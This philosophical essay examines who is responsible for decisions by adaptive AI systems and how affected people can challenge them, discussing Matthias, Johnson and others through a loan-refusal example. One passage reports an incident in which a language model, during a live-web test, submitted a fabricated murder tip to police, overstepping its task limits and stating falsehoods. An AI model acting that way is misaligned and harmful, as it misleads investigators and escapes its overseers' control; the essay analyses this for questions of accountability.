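# Human responsibility for adaptive AI systems and the right to challenge their decisions

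## Adaptive systems, responsibility and challenge: the basic ideas

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour keeps changing after release, because it learns in use, someone retrains it, or it stores experience and draws on it later. Suppose a bank uses such a system to decide on loans. A woman who delivers parcels applies for a loan to replace her van, and the system rejects her application. The employee who tells her had no part in the decision and cannot explain it. The company that built the system delivered it two years ago, and the system has changed since.

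Her case raises the questions of who answers for the refusal and how she can get it reversed if it is wrong. One question can be settled without the other. She could win an appeal and get the money without anybody finding out whose fault the refusal was, or the company could admit a mistake and apologise while the refusal still stood. In the usual terms, the company is the developer, the bank is the operator, and she is the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

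In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn cause harms for which society cannot justly hold anyone responsible. In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) argued that computers are not moral agents but matter morally as parts of human action. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 documents of principles and guidelines for ethical AI to see whether a global agreement was emerging.

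### How behaviour changes after release

The simplest case is a system that keeps learning while it works. Matthias describes the lifts in a ninety-floor office tower, whose control software tries different ways of dispatching them and adjusts its own parameters based on the results. When a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, the software learns to keep idle lifts waiting there. After the conference, it has to learn a different behaviour, and no engineer steps in to make the change.

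With retraining, by contrast, the developer replaces the model at intervals, and it doesn't change in between. The bank's developer might refit the credit model every three months on the latest repayment records. An applicant whom the bank refused in March might have got the loan in April with the same papers, but the change happened on a particular date and somebody approved it.

A system can also change its behaviour without changing its program or parameters, by storing experience. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that saves a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard it was to cross. When the vehicle reaches similar ground, it uses the old estimate to decide whether to drive around it. Two vehicles with identical software would steer differently after a month in different valleys.

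A system can also become less accurate without changing, because the people it is applied to change. Suppose the bank fitted its model when nearly all applicants earned a monthly salary, and many applicants now have irregular income from gig work. The model applies the same rule as before, but it is wrong more often, and about different people. Strictly speaking, this is not an adaptive system. It is included here because an applicant cannot tell the difference from outside, and because such shifts are a common reason for retraining.

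Retraining and stored context are the usual kinds of adaptation in 2026. Kriuk (2026), in the independently published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, writes that foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then put to many uses) adapt to new tasks mainly through prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval. Fine-tuning is a form of retraining, and prompts and retrieved documents are context. Kriuk objects that a person still has to choose the prompt, the training settings and what to retrieve, but those choices can make it easier to identify a responsible person. Systems that continually alter their own parameters without anyone approving the changes are probably rarer in decisions about individual people than in, say, advertising or recommendation, though this is a rough ordering and not a count. A changing population can affect any model that stays in service long enough.

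### When a person is responsible

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone responsible for an act. The control condition is that the person had suitable control over the act and its results, and the epistemic condition is that the person knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the common view is that both conditions are necessary and together they are sufficient. Some philosophers treat the epistemic condition as part of the control condition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes, but it helps to keep them separate here because a bank can meet one without meeting the other.

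Both conditions go back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which names compulsion and ignorance as the two things that make an act involuntary. Under compulsion, the cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries him off. Ignorance excuses only if it concerns the particular circumstances and the person later regrets the act. One of Aristotle's examples is a man who lets off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked. For Aristotle, not knowing right from wrong is no excuse, and neither is ignorance that people bring on themselves. Lawgivers, he observes, double the penalty for a drunken offender because the man could have avoided getting drunk, and they punish carelessness for the same reason.

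In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) considered these excuses from the injured person's point of view. Having one's hand trodden on by accident may hurt as much as having it trodden on out of contempt, but only the contempt gives much reason for resentment. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He couldn't help it" remove the reason to resent that particular injury, without suggesting that the offender is not a responsible adult. Strawson treats "He's only a child" differently because it exempts the offender from ordinary resentment altogether. A bank that pleads ignorance of what its system would do is making the first kind of plea, so even if the plea succeeds, applicants can still demand better of the bank next time.

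According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility*, the most influential account of suitable control that ties responsibility to reasons is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's, from their 1998 book. They require "guidance control", which means that the act comes from the person's own way of making decisions, and that this way of deciding responds to reasons in an intelligible pattern. A man under hypnosis lacks guidance control, since he would do the same whatever reasons he had against it. Fischer and Ravizza do not require that the person could have done otherwise. They rely on a type of example from Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones does something of his own accord while Black, unnoticed, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones could not have avoided doing it, yet he seems responsible. Matthias borrows Fischer and Ravizza's phrase about control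 "in a suitable sense", but he also requires a choice among available alternatives, which they do not.

All this concerns a person's own acts. The bank's own act was to use a system, and the system produced the loan refusal. The encyclopedia entry quotes Carolina Sartorio's principle that someone who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided that the relevant epistemic conditions hold. The bank bought the system freely, so on this principle its responsibility for the refusal depends largely on what it knew or could have foreseen.

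And that is where philosophers disagree most. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the epistemic condition, John presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. To blame him directly, one would at first sight want him to have been aware of four things:

- what he was doing
- what made it wrong
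- what might come of it
- that he could have done something else

The third is the one that matters for the loan. Some philosophers hold that John must have thought of a broken arm in particular, others that he need only have thought somebody might get hurt, and most frame the requirement as what he could reasonably have foreseen. Everyone at the bank knew that the system would turn down some people who would have repaid. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen that it would start turning down parcel drivers because of a pattern it picked up last month. Whether the bank meets the epistemic condition depends on whether it had to foresee the general outcome or the specific one, and philosophers have not settled which.

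People can also be at fault for their own ignorance. John may have thrown away the instruction booklet on his first day at the gym, or walked past a sign that read "Caution: activates treadmill". Philosophers then trace his blame for the fall back to that earlier lapse. Some, including Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy, take a stricter view and accept this only if the chain of lapses begins with an act that the person consciously believed to be wrong at the time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view would rule out most everyday blame. Under it, a developer who never thought of testing how a model behaves after six months of updates would usually escape blame, while one who thought of it and knowingly skipped it would not. The phrase "should have known" in the epistemic condition fits the less strict view, on which the first developer may be at fault too.

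Responsibility is sometimes hard to assign because many people contributed to a harm, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s that did not learn, gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. It also reports that Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the case, concluded that it is hard to blame a single person. In such cases, many of those involved could have acted differently, and the problem is to find the responsible people and divide the blame among them. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but no one meets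 the conditions for responsibility.

### Blame, answers and compensation

"Responsible" can mean several things even when everybody agrees on the facts. Matthias imagines a family that owns a robot dog, an advanced version of Sony's AIBO, that adjusts its walk to perform better. The dog learns that galloping saves battery, gallops about the flat, runs into a small child and injures him.

A person is blameworthy if they are a fitting target of blame for what happened. The parents hardly did anything wrong by switching on a toy that the manufacturer sells for use around children. The engineers are blameworthy if they watched a prototype speed up in a small room and shipped it anyway. But if they tested it carefully and saw nothing of the kind, it is hard to say what they did wrong.

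Answerability here means owing others an account of one's reasons and conduct, whether or not one is to blame. Philosophers use the word in several ways, some of them closer to blame. In either case, the manufacturer owes the parents an explanation of why the robot could change its speed without a limit, what the engineers tested, and what they will do about the other robots, even if that explanation clears everyone. Matthias starts from a definition of a responsible person as someone who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or who is rightly open to reactions such as resentment and praise. The first half of this definition is close to answerability and the second to blameworthiness, so an argument that defeats one may not apply to the other.

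Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty, and it does not always require fault. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for the child's treatment even if every engineer was careful. Under a rule that requires fault, perhaps nobody is liable, and the family or its insurer bears the cost. Matthias notes that product liability differs between countries, and that we can still ask who is morally responsible when the law finds no one liable. But he treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his paper, which makes it easy to overlook that a legislature can decide who pays without settling whether anyone was to blame.

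The parcel driver, who may not care much about blame, first needs the bank to explain its refusal, because without an explanation she may not know whether she has anything to complain about.

### Challenging the refusal

To challenge a decision is to say that it is wrong and ask someone who can change it to do so. A decision is contestable if the person affected can challenge it and, if it is wrong, have it reversed. Several related ideas have similar names, but a bank can offer all of them and still leave an applicant with no way to get a refusal overturned.

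An explanation can help someone challenge a decision, but it does not change the decision itself. The bank might tell the applicant that existing debt counted most heavily against her. If she then sees that the debt belongs to another customer with the same name, she has grounds for a challenge. She could also challenge the decision without an explanation, by showing that she repaid an old loan the bank still lists as open, even if she never learns how much weight the system gave it. In their survey of guidelines, Jobin and colleagues code explainability under transparency, and challenge and redress under justice and fairness.

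Recourse is advice on how to get a better decision next time. A bank might tell an applicant it has refused to bring her debt below a certain sum and apply again in six months. If she really has debts, this may be the most useful thing anyone tells her. But the advice treats the refusal as correct, so the woman with the namesake's debt would in effect be advised to pay off money she never borrowed.

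To challenge the decision, she needs human review, in which a person with authority to change the decision re-examines it. An employee who can only read the score off the screen again and confirm it does not have that authority, whatever the bank calls the procedure. Human oversight often does not provide such a review. Bank staff may watch the refusal rate, check a sample of cases every week and have the power to switch the system off, but they do this to maintain the system's general performance, and she has no say in whether they look at her file. If they find that the system wrongly refuses two creditworthy applicants in a hundred, they may reasonably decide that this is good enough, even though she may be one of the two.

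## Matthias's argument that learning machines leave a responsibility gap

Suppose the bank's system refused the parcel driver because of a pattern it learned after installation. The developer can say the system it delivered contained no such pattern, and the bank can say it followed the developer's instructions. If Matthias is right, both excuses can be valid at once, so nobody can justly hold either company responsible for the refusal.

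### The argument step by step

People normally divide responsibility for a machine between its manufacturer and its operator. As long as the machine works to specification, the operator is responsible for what it does, because she accepted that responsibility by switching it on. If it departs from the specification, it has a flaw, and the manufacturer is responsible. For Matthias, the operating manual makes this division possible because it sets out what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can handle it predictably and according to her own decisions. With everyday things, shared knowledge may serve as the manual. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns down his house with one is fully responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, since nobody expects candles to explode.

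Learning machines upset this division. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can justly hold a person responsible for something unless that person had enough control over it.
2. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do.
3. When a machine learns in use, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation, so no manual can pass on that control.
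4. In many uses, nobody can supervise the machine closely enough to make up for this.
5. Society will not give such machines up.
6. So there will be more and more harms for which nobody can justly hold anyone responsible.

The first four steps already imply that there are harms for which no one is responsible. The claim that society will not give up the machines only rules out the obvious solution, which is to stop using them.

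Matthias can infer a loss of control from a failure to predict because he treats the epistemic condition as part of the control condition. On his account, a manufacturer who cannot tell what his machine will do next has lost control of it, even if he designed every part.

He also accepts that some harms have no responsible person even without learning machines. In his example, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, in a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. Matthias never says exactly why a harm from a learning machine should trouble us more than this one. The most likely reason is that nobody causes a sandstorm, but people built the learning machine and put it to work, so it seems that one of them ought to answer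 for the harm.

Two recent papers present Matthias's position as more extreme than it is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), on governing groups of people and AI agents, classes him as a "fatalist" who thinks the gap is irresolvable. But Matthias claims only that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge it, and he ends by asking for a way to address it in moral practice and legislation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies his argument to present-day AI agents on the ground that users, developers and others lack "complete control" over them. Matthias requires only enough control for responsibility, which is a much weaker condition. Hardly any drivers have complete control of their cars, for example, but they are still responsible for most of their collisions.

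### How programmers lose control

To show that nobody can predict a learning machine, Matthias goes through programming techniques in order and asks what the programmer gives up with each.

A programmer who writes code line by line gives up no control. She writes every statement the machine executes, can inspect its memory at any time, and can explain the program to someone who then checks the explanation. Any error is her own, and she can find and fix it. This picture is idealised. The Therac-25 did not learn, and its software errors still reached patients, but those errors could at least be found in the code.

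A rule-based system, such as one that diagnoses faults in motors, holds a list of facts and rules in a logical language. A separate program searches the list for deductions that fit the case. The programmer no longer sets the order of the steps, and she may not know how the search proceeds. She can still read every rule and correct any that are wrong, so Matthias does not think this loss of control is a big problem.

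A neural network has no list of rules. Its trainers show it examples and gradually adjust its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, until the output is close to what they want. They can train it to make distinctions that they could not have written down as a procedure. But the network's knowledge is spread over a large table of numbers, so the programmer cannot look up what it has learned. She also cannot see what it has failed to learn, which Matthias considers even more important. She can only try test cases and draw conclusions from the results, as examiners do with students.

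Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that the lifts use, also makes those tests less useful. Engineers can test an ordinary network, leave it unchanged, and know that the network in service is the one they tested. A system that keeps learning in service has changed by the next day, so they can never finish checking it.

To find a way through a maze, for example, a genetic algorithm generates many random sequences of left and right turns, discards those that hit walls or go in circles, and recombines the more successful ones until one reaches the exit. The programmer still decides what the symbols are and what they mean. In genetic programming, the computer evolves whole programs in this way. According to Matthias, the programmer then loses even that control, because a machine has written the code and she does not know exactly what it contains and cannot check it for errors.

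Autonomous agents, such as programs that index the internet or robots that move about a flat, also operate out of their maker's sight. If something goes wrong, the maker may find out too late to correct it.

Matthias adds that the control the programmer loses passes to the people and situations the machine encounters. He writes in his abstract that the manufacturer is "in principle" unable to predict the machine's behavior, but in the text he argues only that it is typically not possible to predict how so many users and situations will influence the machine.

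### The lift that did not come

The lift case illustrates these steps. Sixteen lifts serve a ninety-floor tower, and their control software is meant to keep the overall waiting time as short as possible. One day, it leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a business meeting, which costs a good deal of money.

Matthias does not say why no lift came, but there is one possible reason. Suppose the conference on that floor has just ended. The software has been keeping idle lifts there, but it tries keeping them in the lobby instead and continues because the average wait falls. When the executive presses the button during the busiest hour of the day, the software keeps sending lifts to floors where more people are waiting. Nothing has broken, and the software is still working towards the goal its makers set, using a method it learned that week.

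The building's owner ran the lifts as the manual instructed, and no manual could have told him where the lifts would be at that hour. The original discussion doesn't mention the owner, but what Matthias says about manuals applies to him. The manufacturer supplied a suitable algorithm and can perhaps prove mathematically that it will approach the shortest overall waiting time in the long run. But the software has changed its own parameters since delivery, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the half-hour wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for "this specific behaviour of the machine".

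When a lift system that uses reinforcement learning strands people, Matthias regards the error as a precondition of learning and not merely as a product defect for which the manufacturer is responsible. The software can find out whether the lobby is a better place for idle lifts only by sending them there and measuring how long people wait. Some of these trials make people wait longer, but without them the software would still be holding lifts for a conference that had ended. A proof that the system will eventually perform almost perfectly doesn't rule out these errors, because they happen while it is still learning.

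This shows that some trials must go badly, but the engineers can largely control how badly. They could have added a rule that any call older than five minutes goes first. The executive would then probably have made his meeting, without anyone having to predict anything. A speed limit would likewise have limited the harm the robot dog could do. Matthias writes that the creator of such a system has to "explicitly permit" its errors, and someone who can permit errors can usually limit them.

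Matthias also considers a statistical defence, in which the manufacturer claims that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance. He rejects it because the figure doesn't guarantee against errors. An invented example supports him. Suppose people make 10,000 trips a day in the tower and the best possible average wait is 30 seconds. The best possible total is then 300,000 seconds, and 1% of that is 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes. The executive's half hour is less than this, so the lifts could strand him and still be within 1% of the optimum that day.

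So a good average does not settle who should answer for his missed meeting. But the manufacturer can work out from the same kind of figures that, with enough lifts in enough buildings, somebody will eventually be stranded. The manufacturer therefore meets the epistemic condition if it requires only foreseeing such waits in general. Matthias assumes, without argument, that it requires more.

### The vehicle, the cancer test and the dog

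The case of the Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground is similar to the lift case. The vehicle falls into a hole although its operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer can say that similar pictures usually do show similar ground, and that the vehicle gathered the pictures itself after it landed. When the robot dog injures a child, Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible, and leaves the question open.

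The cancer case fits the argument less well. A system by Zhou and colleagues looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies, for use where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took much less care to avoid false alarms, which can cause healthy patients great distress and expense. Matthias nonetheless holds that the programmer, who did the best he could, is not to blame as long as everyone clearly knows the machine's limitations beforehand. But somebody did foresee the false alarms and preferred them to missed cancers. That was probably the right choice, and if so, the programmer escapes blame because he chose well, not because he lacked control.

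Matthias also uses this case to argue that supervision is often impossible. It would be pointless to demand that an expert check every diagnosis, he says, because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. In other cases, the machine has information that its operator lacks, as a car's navigation computer does. Or it handles too many variables too quickly for anyone to follow, as in a nuclear power plant. He also mentions economic reasons, but these are weaker, because an operator who could pay for supervision but doesn't has made a choice.

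Even the cancer system may allow some checking. Matthias himself says a false alarm is not immediately life-threatening, so there may be time to send the images to a pathologist in the nearest city before anyone operates. Supervision is easier in the parcel driver's case, because a bank employee can read her file, ask her for missing papers and spend a day on it.

### The decision to sell

In a footnote to the lift case, Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual does not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is a large concession. Nobody could predict the half-hour wait, but the manufacturer had full control over what he sold and what he printed in the manual. If people who are responsible for an act are also responsible for its foreseeable consequences, the manufacturer may be responsible for the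 wait too.

If the manufacturer prints a warning that the lifts try out new ways of working and that someone will occasionally wait a very long time, the building's owner knows this too. On Matthias's own account of manuals, the owner then accepts responsibility by switching the lifts on. So it seems that either the manufacturer failed to warn or the owner knowingly took the risk.

Matthias could reply that a general warning gives nobody control over what happens on a particular morning. That is true, but it is also true of candles. The man who burned down his house presumably didn't predict the fire. He knew what sort of thing candles do, and Matthias holds him fully responsible. If that knowledge is enough for responsibility, Matthias needs to explain why similar knowledge about lifts is not.

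The footnote does contain the defence that there might have been no safe system to sell instead. This relies on the claim that society cannot do without learning machines, which Matthias gives little support for. He names planetary exploration, traffic control and automated medical diagnosis as tasks that "simple, verifiable algorithms" cannot solve, and says that leaving them undone seems unacceptable to most citizens today. He does not cite evidence of what citizens think or compare what the alternatives would cost.

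The claim that society needs learning machines is hard to believe in the case of lifts. Office towers had lifts long before any of them could learn, and going back to those would make the average wait somewhat longer. The claim is more plausible for diagnosing lung cancer in a district without a pathologist, where the alternative may be no diagnosis at all. It therefore needs a separate argument for each use, and even where society does need such machines, a company is still free not to sell a particular one.

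A middle course is to retrain a system at intervals and test each release. Matthias thinks this will not work in surroundings that change quickly, and he may be right about a busy set of lifts. Loan repayments come in over months and years, so a lender probably loses little by updating its model every quarter. A lender that lets its model change daily instead has chosen the less predictable option when a more predictable one was available.

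### Distance without learning

Much of the loss of control that Matthias describes would remain if the machines stopped learning. A neural network is just as hard to interpret once its weights are fixed. The vehicle in the sandstorm did not learn, and its technician lost control of it because of the distance between Earth and Mars. Of the techniques he discusses, only reinforcement learning, as he describes it, has to keep changing the machine while it is in use.

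A 2026 incident illustrates the effect of distance alone. On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the website had given no description.

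Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October. The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action and judges that the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

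Learning during use does not explain the tip. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) had introduced the model nine months earlier, and a language model of this kind does not change its weights while it works. Matthias did, however, expect such a delay with agents that act out of their makers' sight.

Yet the incident does not seem to leave a responsibility gap. Anthropic both developed and operated the model. Probably nobody there could have predicted that message, but people there chose to run the test on live websites. They told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny. They could have blocked forms altogether, which would have stopped the tip whatever the model wrote, and they could have read the logs sooner. After the incident, Anthropic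 turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, a step it could have taken before July.

Matthias writes that the errors of adaptive machines "must be attributed to the machine itself", whereas Johnson concludes that what a computer does is part of the actions of the people who build and use it. The Philadelphia tip fits her view better, but it is an easy case because one company made all the choices. The parcel driver has to deal with two companies: a developer that can change the model but may never see her file, and a bank that has her file but may not know what the last update changed.

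## Johnson's argument that computer systems are parts of human action

Johnson argues that a computer never acts alone but is part of what people do with it, and that its design makes a moral difference to what they do. She rejects the view of some philosophers that computers are, or may become, moral agents, meaning beings whose conduct can be right or wrong in the way a person's can. She also rejects the view of others that computers are mere machines, so that morality concerns only the people who use them. Johnson doesn't mention Matthias, but if she is right, the developer and the bank refused the parcel driver's loan through their system, even if neither knew what pattern it had learned.

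### Five conditions for an action

All behaviour has causes, but only some of it has reasons. A man who sneezes has no reason for sneezing. To separate actions from mere behaviour, Johnson takes five conditions from contemporary action theory:

1. The agent has an internal mental state, consisting of beliefs, desires and an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving an arm.
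3. The mental state causes the outward event.
4. The event has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, that is, someone who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson grants that computers meet the last four with little difficulty. When a computer runs, its internal states cause pixels to change on a screen or a signal to go out to another machine. That signal may warm a room slightly or switch off somebody's life support. She admits that "internal" is hard to define for a machine whose states are all physical. It is just as hard to define for a person, whose brain states are physical too.

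Johnson denies that computers have the required mental state, above all an intending to act. Suppose John and Jack both believe that a woman is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and see a gun within reach. John picks it up and shoots, but Jack does not. Their beliefs and desires are the same, so Johnson explains the difference by saying that John formed an intending to act and Jack didn't. She thinks John's intending came from his freedom, and that responsibility makes no sense without such freedom.

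Some philosophers reply that computers may be free too, since neural networks learn to behave in ways their programmers don't understand. Johnson answers that a computer might be non-deterministic without being free as humans are. We have no way of knowing whether computers and humans are alike in the morally relevant respect, which she herself calls mysterious.

This is probably the weakest step in the paper. If we cannot know whether computers have the right kind of freedom, we cannot know whether they could be agents, but Johnson makes the much stronger claim that they "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. The story of John and Jack also doesn't show that people have this freedom. Someone who thinks all human behaviour has sufficient causes would say that the two men must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how much they feared prison.

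### Designer, artifact and user

Johnson claims that computers and other artifacts have intentionality, in the philosophical sense of being about or directed at something, as a belief about rain is. A thing can therefore have intentionality without having intentions. Johnson thinks an artifact has it because its designer made it to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, much as a mathematical function does. For example, a search engine returns a list of pages when someone types in a few words. Its designer never specified that list, but did decide what kind of input the engine accepts and how it processes that input.

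Like a computer, a stick turns inputs into outputs, since someone can swing it to hit a rock. But nobody designed the stick for this, and Johnson says that natural things could not have been otherwise. The designers of a search engine could have made it rank pages differently, which is why Johnson does not treat computers as morally neutral in the way that sticks and storms are.

An artifact's intentionality has no effect until a user supplies input. So Johnson argues that when a person acts with an artifact, the action depends on what the designer meant the artifact to do, how it is set to behave, and what the user wants from it. She compares the artifact to a prosthesis, because the user could not act in the same way without it. In the loan case, the developer is the designer and the bank is the user. The developer built a model that turns an applicant's record into a score, and the bank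 chose to refuse applicants with low scores. The parcel driver would not have received this refusal without both choices.

One can still describe the system by itself and say that it refused her. Johnson calls this description an abstraction, since it takes the computer out of the social arrangements that give it a function. She also thinks it is dangerous, because people who get used to describing computers this way start to believe that technology develops by a logic of its own and stop asking who could have designed it better. Brey (2014) similarly argues that artifacts can be "moral factors" in an arrangement of people and things without being moral agents.

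### The landmine and the program that learns

Soldiers bury a landmine during a battle. Many years later, a child playing in the field steps on it and dies. By then the designer and the soldiers are far away, and nobody has given the mine an order. It explodes under enough weight, whoever is standing on it. The mine therefore seems to have acted by itself, and of necessity.

Johnson thinks this is a mistake, because people created both the mine's independence and its necessity. A designer made it respond to any weight, and soldiers chose the field. None of them meant to kill this child, but their intentions explain why a mine was there and why it went off. The example also helps show how one can judge an artifact without treating it as an agent. Johnson describes the mine's intentionality as narrow and indiscriminate. Someone could have designed the mine to disarm itself after a year. It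 would have been no more of an agent, but it probably would not have killed the child.

The landmine does exactly what its designer expected, so we can learn little from it about adaptive systems. Johnson's example of an adaptive system is an imagined program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm, a self-copying program, in each one it finds. The program learns which techniques work on which kind of machine, so it doesn't have to try them all on the next computer. After a while, neither the designer nor the person who launched it knows precisely how it gets into each computer.

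Johnson argues that learning does not change the relation between the program and the people behind it. "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn," she writes, and when it breaks into a computer, it acts together with its designer and its user. This is so even if they do not know exactly what it does. Their ignorance only means that they are taking a risk by starting something they may not fully understand, with consequences they cannot foresee. She adds that designers and users of such systems should be careful about what they put into the world.

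Her remark about learning is true, but what a system learns also depends on the people it learns from. In 1961, Donald Michie described a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and holds coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. The operator chooses the machine's move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a defeat, he removes the beads that led to it, and after a win he adds more of the winning colours. With enough games, the machine stops losing. It always learns by the rule Michie set, but the beads that end up in the boxes also depend on who played against it and how. Similarly, the bank's developer chose the rule by which the credit model updates, but the repayments of thousands of strangers determined what it learned about parcel drivers.

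The worm is also an easy case for Johnson, because breaking into other people's computers is wrong whatever the program learns. It therefore cannot rule out that a program's learning affects how much blame people deserve when they had a lawful purpose and took precautions.

### Where Johnson and Matthias part

Johnson and Matthias agree that learning programs do things that neither their makers nor their users can predict. They also agree, more or less, that nobody should hold the machine responsible. Matthias attributes errors to the machine but never proposes to blame it, and there would be no responsibility gap if a machine could bear the responsibility. So Johnson's argument that computers are not moral agents does not refute him and, if anything, rules out one way of filling the gap. Only her positive claim, that people act through their machines, counts against his conclusion.

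Matthias and Johnson disagree about what a person must have controlled to be responsible. Matthias requires control over the particular behaviour that caused the harm, and the lift manufacturer had no control over the half-hour wait. Johnson considers a larger action that includes designing the machine and putting it to use, and people did control that action. The decision to sell such a machine, which Matthias sets aside, is therefore central to her argument.

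Matthias and Johnson also differ about who takes the risk. In a footnote on the cancer test, Matthias writes that "society as a whole" decides to employ a risky technology because it assumes that the benefits outweigh the risks. Johnson says that the designer and the user take the risk. Matthias's description may suit a test that a health ministry has approved for districts without a pathologist. It doesn't suit the loan system, because the bank and the developer, not society, decided to let the credit model learn from last month's repayments. They presumably expected to gain from it.

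Yet Johnson does not say that the designer and user are responsible for the harm, and one of her own premises is an obstacle to saying so. Early in the paper, when she sets out the usual view of moral agency, she says that people are not held responsible for consequences "that they could not foresee". Later she says that the designer and user of a learning program start actions with consequences that they cannot foresee. Together, these statements seem to excuse the designer and user, which is what Matthias concludes.

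Johnson could avoid this problem by saying that it is enough to foresee the general kind of harm. Whoever launches the worm can foresee that it will get into computers, though not which technique it will use. But she doesn't say this, and philosophers haven't settled whether foreseeing the general kind is enough. Her account therefore gives good reason to doubt that there is a gap, but doesn't prove that there is none.

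### Weaker kinds of moral agency

Other philosophers accept that computers lack human freedom but still call some computers moral agents. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) define an agent as a system that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Such an agent is a moral agent if it can do good or evil, even if it has no free will or mental states.

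Whether something meets the criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer takes into account. The matchbox machine counts as adaptable to someone who watches only its games, because its way of choosing moves changes, but not to someone who can also see the beads and read the instructions, because they find one fixed rule. A loan applicant is like the person who sees only the games.

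Floridi and Sanders call such agents accountable but not responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with their comparison to dogs. People can correct a dog that damages property without thinking it morally responsible, and they could likewise modify or delete a program that does harm. Floridi and Sanders see an advantage in this, because people would then feel less need to find a human to blame in every case. But accountability in this sense doesn't include answerability, because deleting a program doesn't give anyone an account of what it did.

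Johnson replied in her 2006 paper that levels of abstraction that leave out the designers and users are irrelevant to whether computers are moral agents. In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Keith Miller (2008) also reject separating computer systems from their designers and from the social conditions in which people make and use them, which Powers (2013) calls "untethering" in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*. This matters in practice because, according to the encyclopedia entry, treating the program as an independent agent leaves open who has to deal with it when it malfunctions and who should make amends. For example, if the bank deletes a model that wrongly refused the parcel driver a loan, that does not give her the money for a van.

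The reply is less convincing as an argument about agency. Children owe their existence and many of their beliefs to other people but still grow up to be moral agents. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) compares programmers to parents, who influence a person's moral decisions without being the only cause of them. He calls the demand for robust free will a "red herring", since culture, education and brain chemistry shape human choices too, and humans may not have that kind of freedom either.

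Sullins counts a robot as a moral agent if no one else directly controls it, if its behaviour is so complex that people have to explain it by an apparent intention to do good or harm, and if they can make sense of that behaviour only by assuming that the robot has a responsibility to someone, as a nurse has to her patients. A robot that did a nurse's work and understood its role would qualify, although in 2006 he knew of no such machine. Johnson could answer that a robot, unlike a child, is built to order and installed to do a job for a customer. That is a good reason to hold the builder and the customer responsible for the robot, but it doesn't show that the robot isn't an agent as well.

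Powers raises a more awkward objection, because he worked out the five conditions with Johnson. He keeps the traditional theory of action and argues that a computer could one day meet the condition that she says it cannot. He reasons that if human beings are entirely physical, they have nothing that a computer must lack in principle. A computer would act for its own reasons if it had internal states that were about things in the world and that caused its behaviour, whether or not it was conscious. We could not inspect those states directly, but we cannot inspect another person's reasons either, and have to rely on what that person says and does. Johnson's point that we cannot know whether computers are free in the human way is therefore a poor reason to treat them differently from people. She can insist that intending requires freedom, but then her case depends on the part she calls mysterious.

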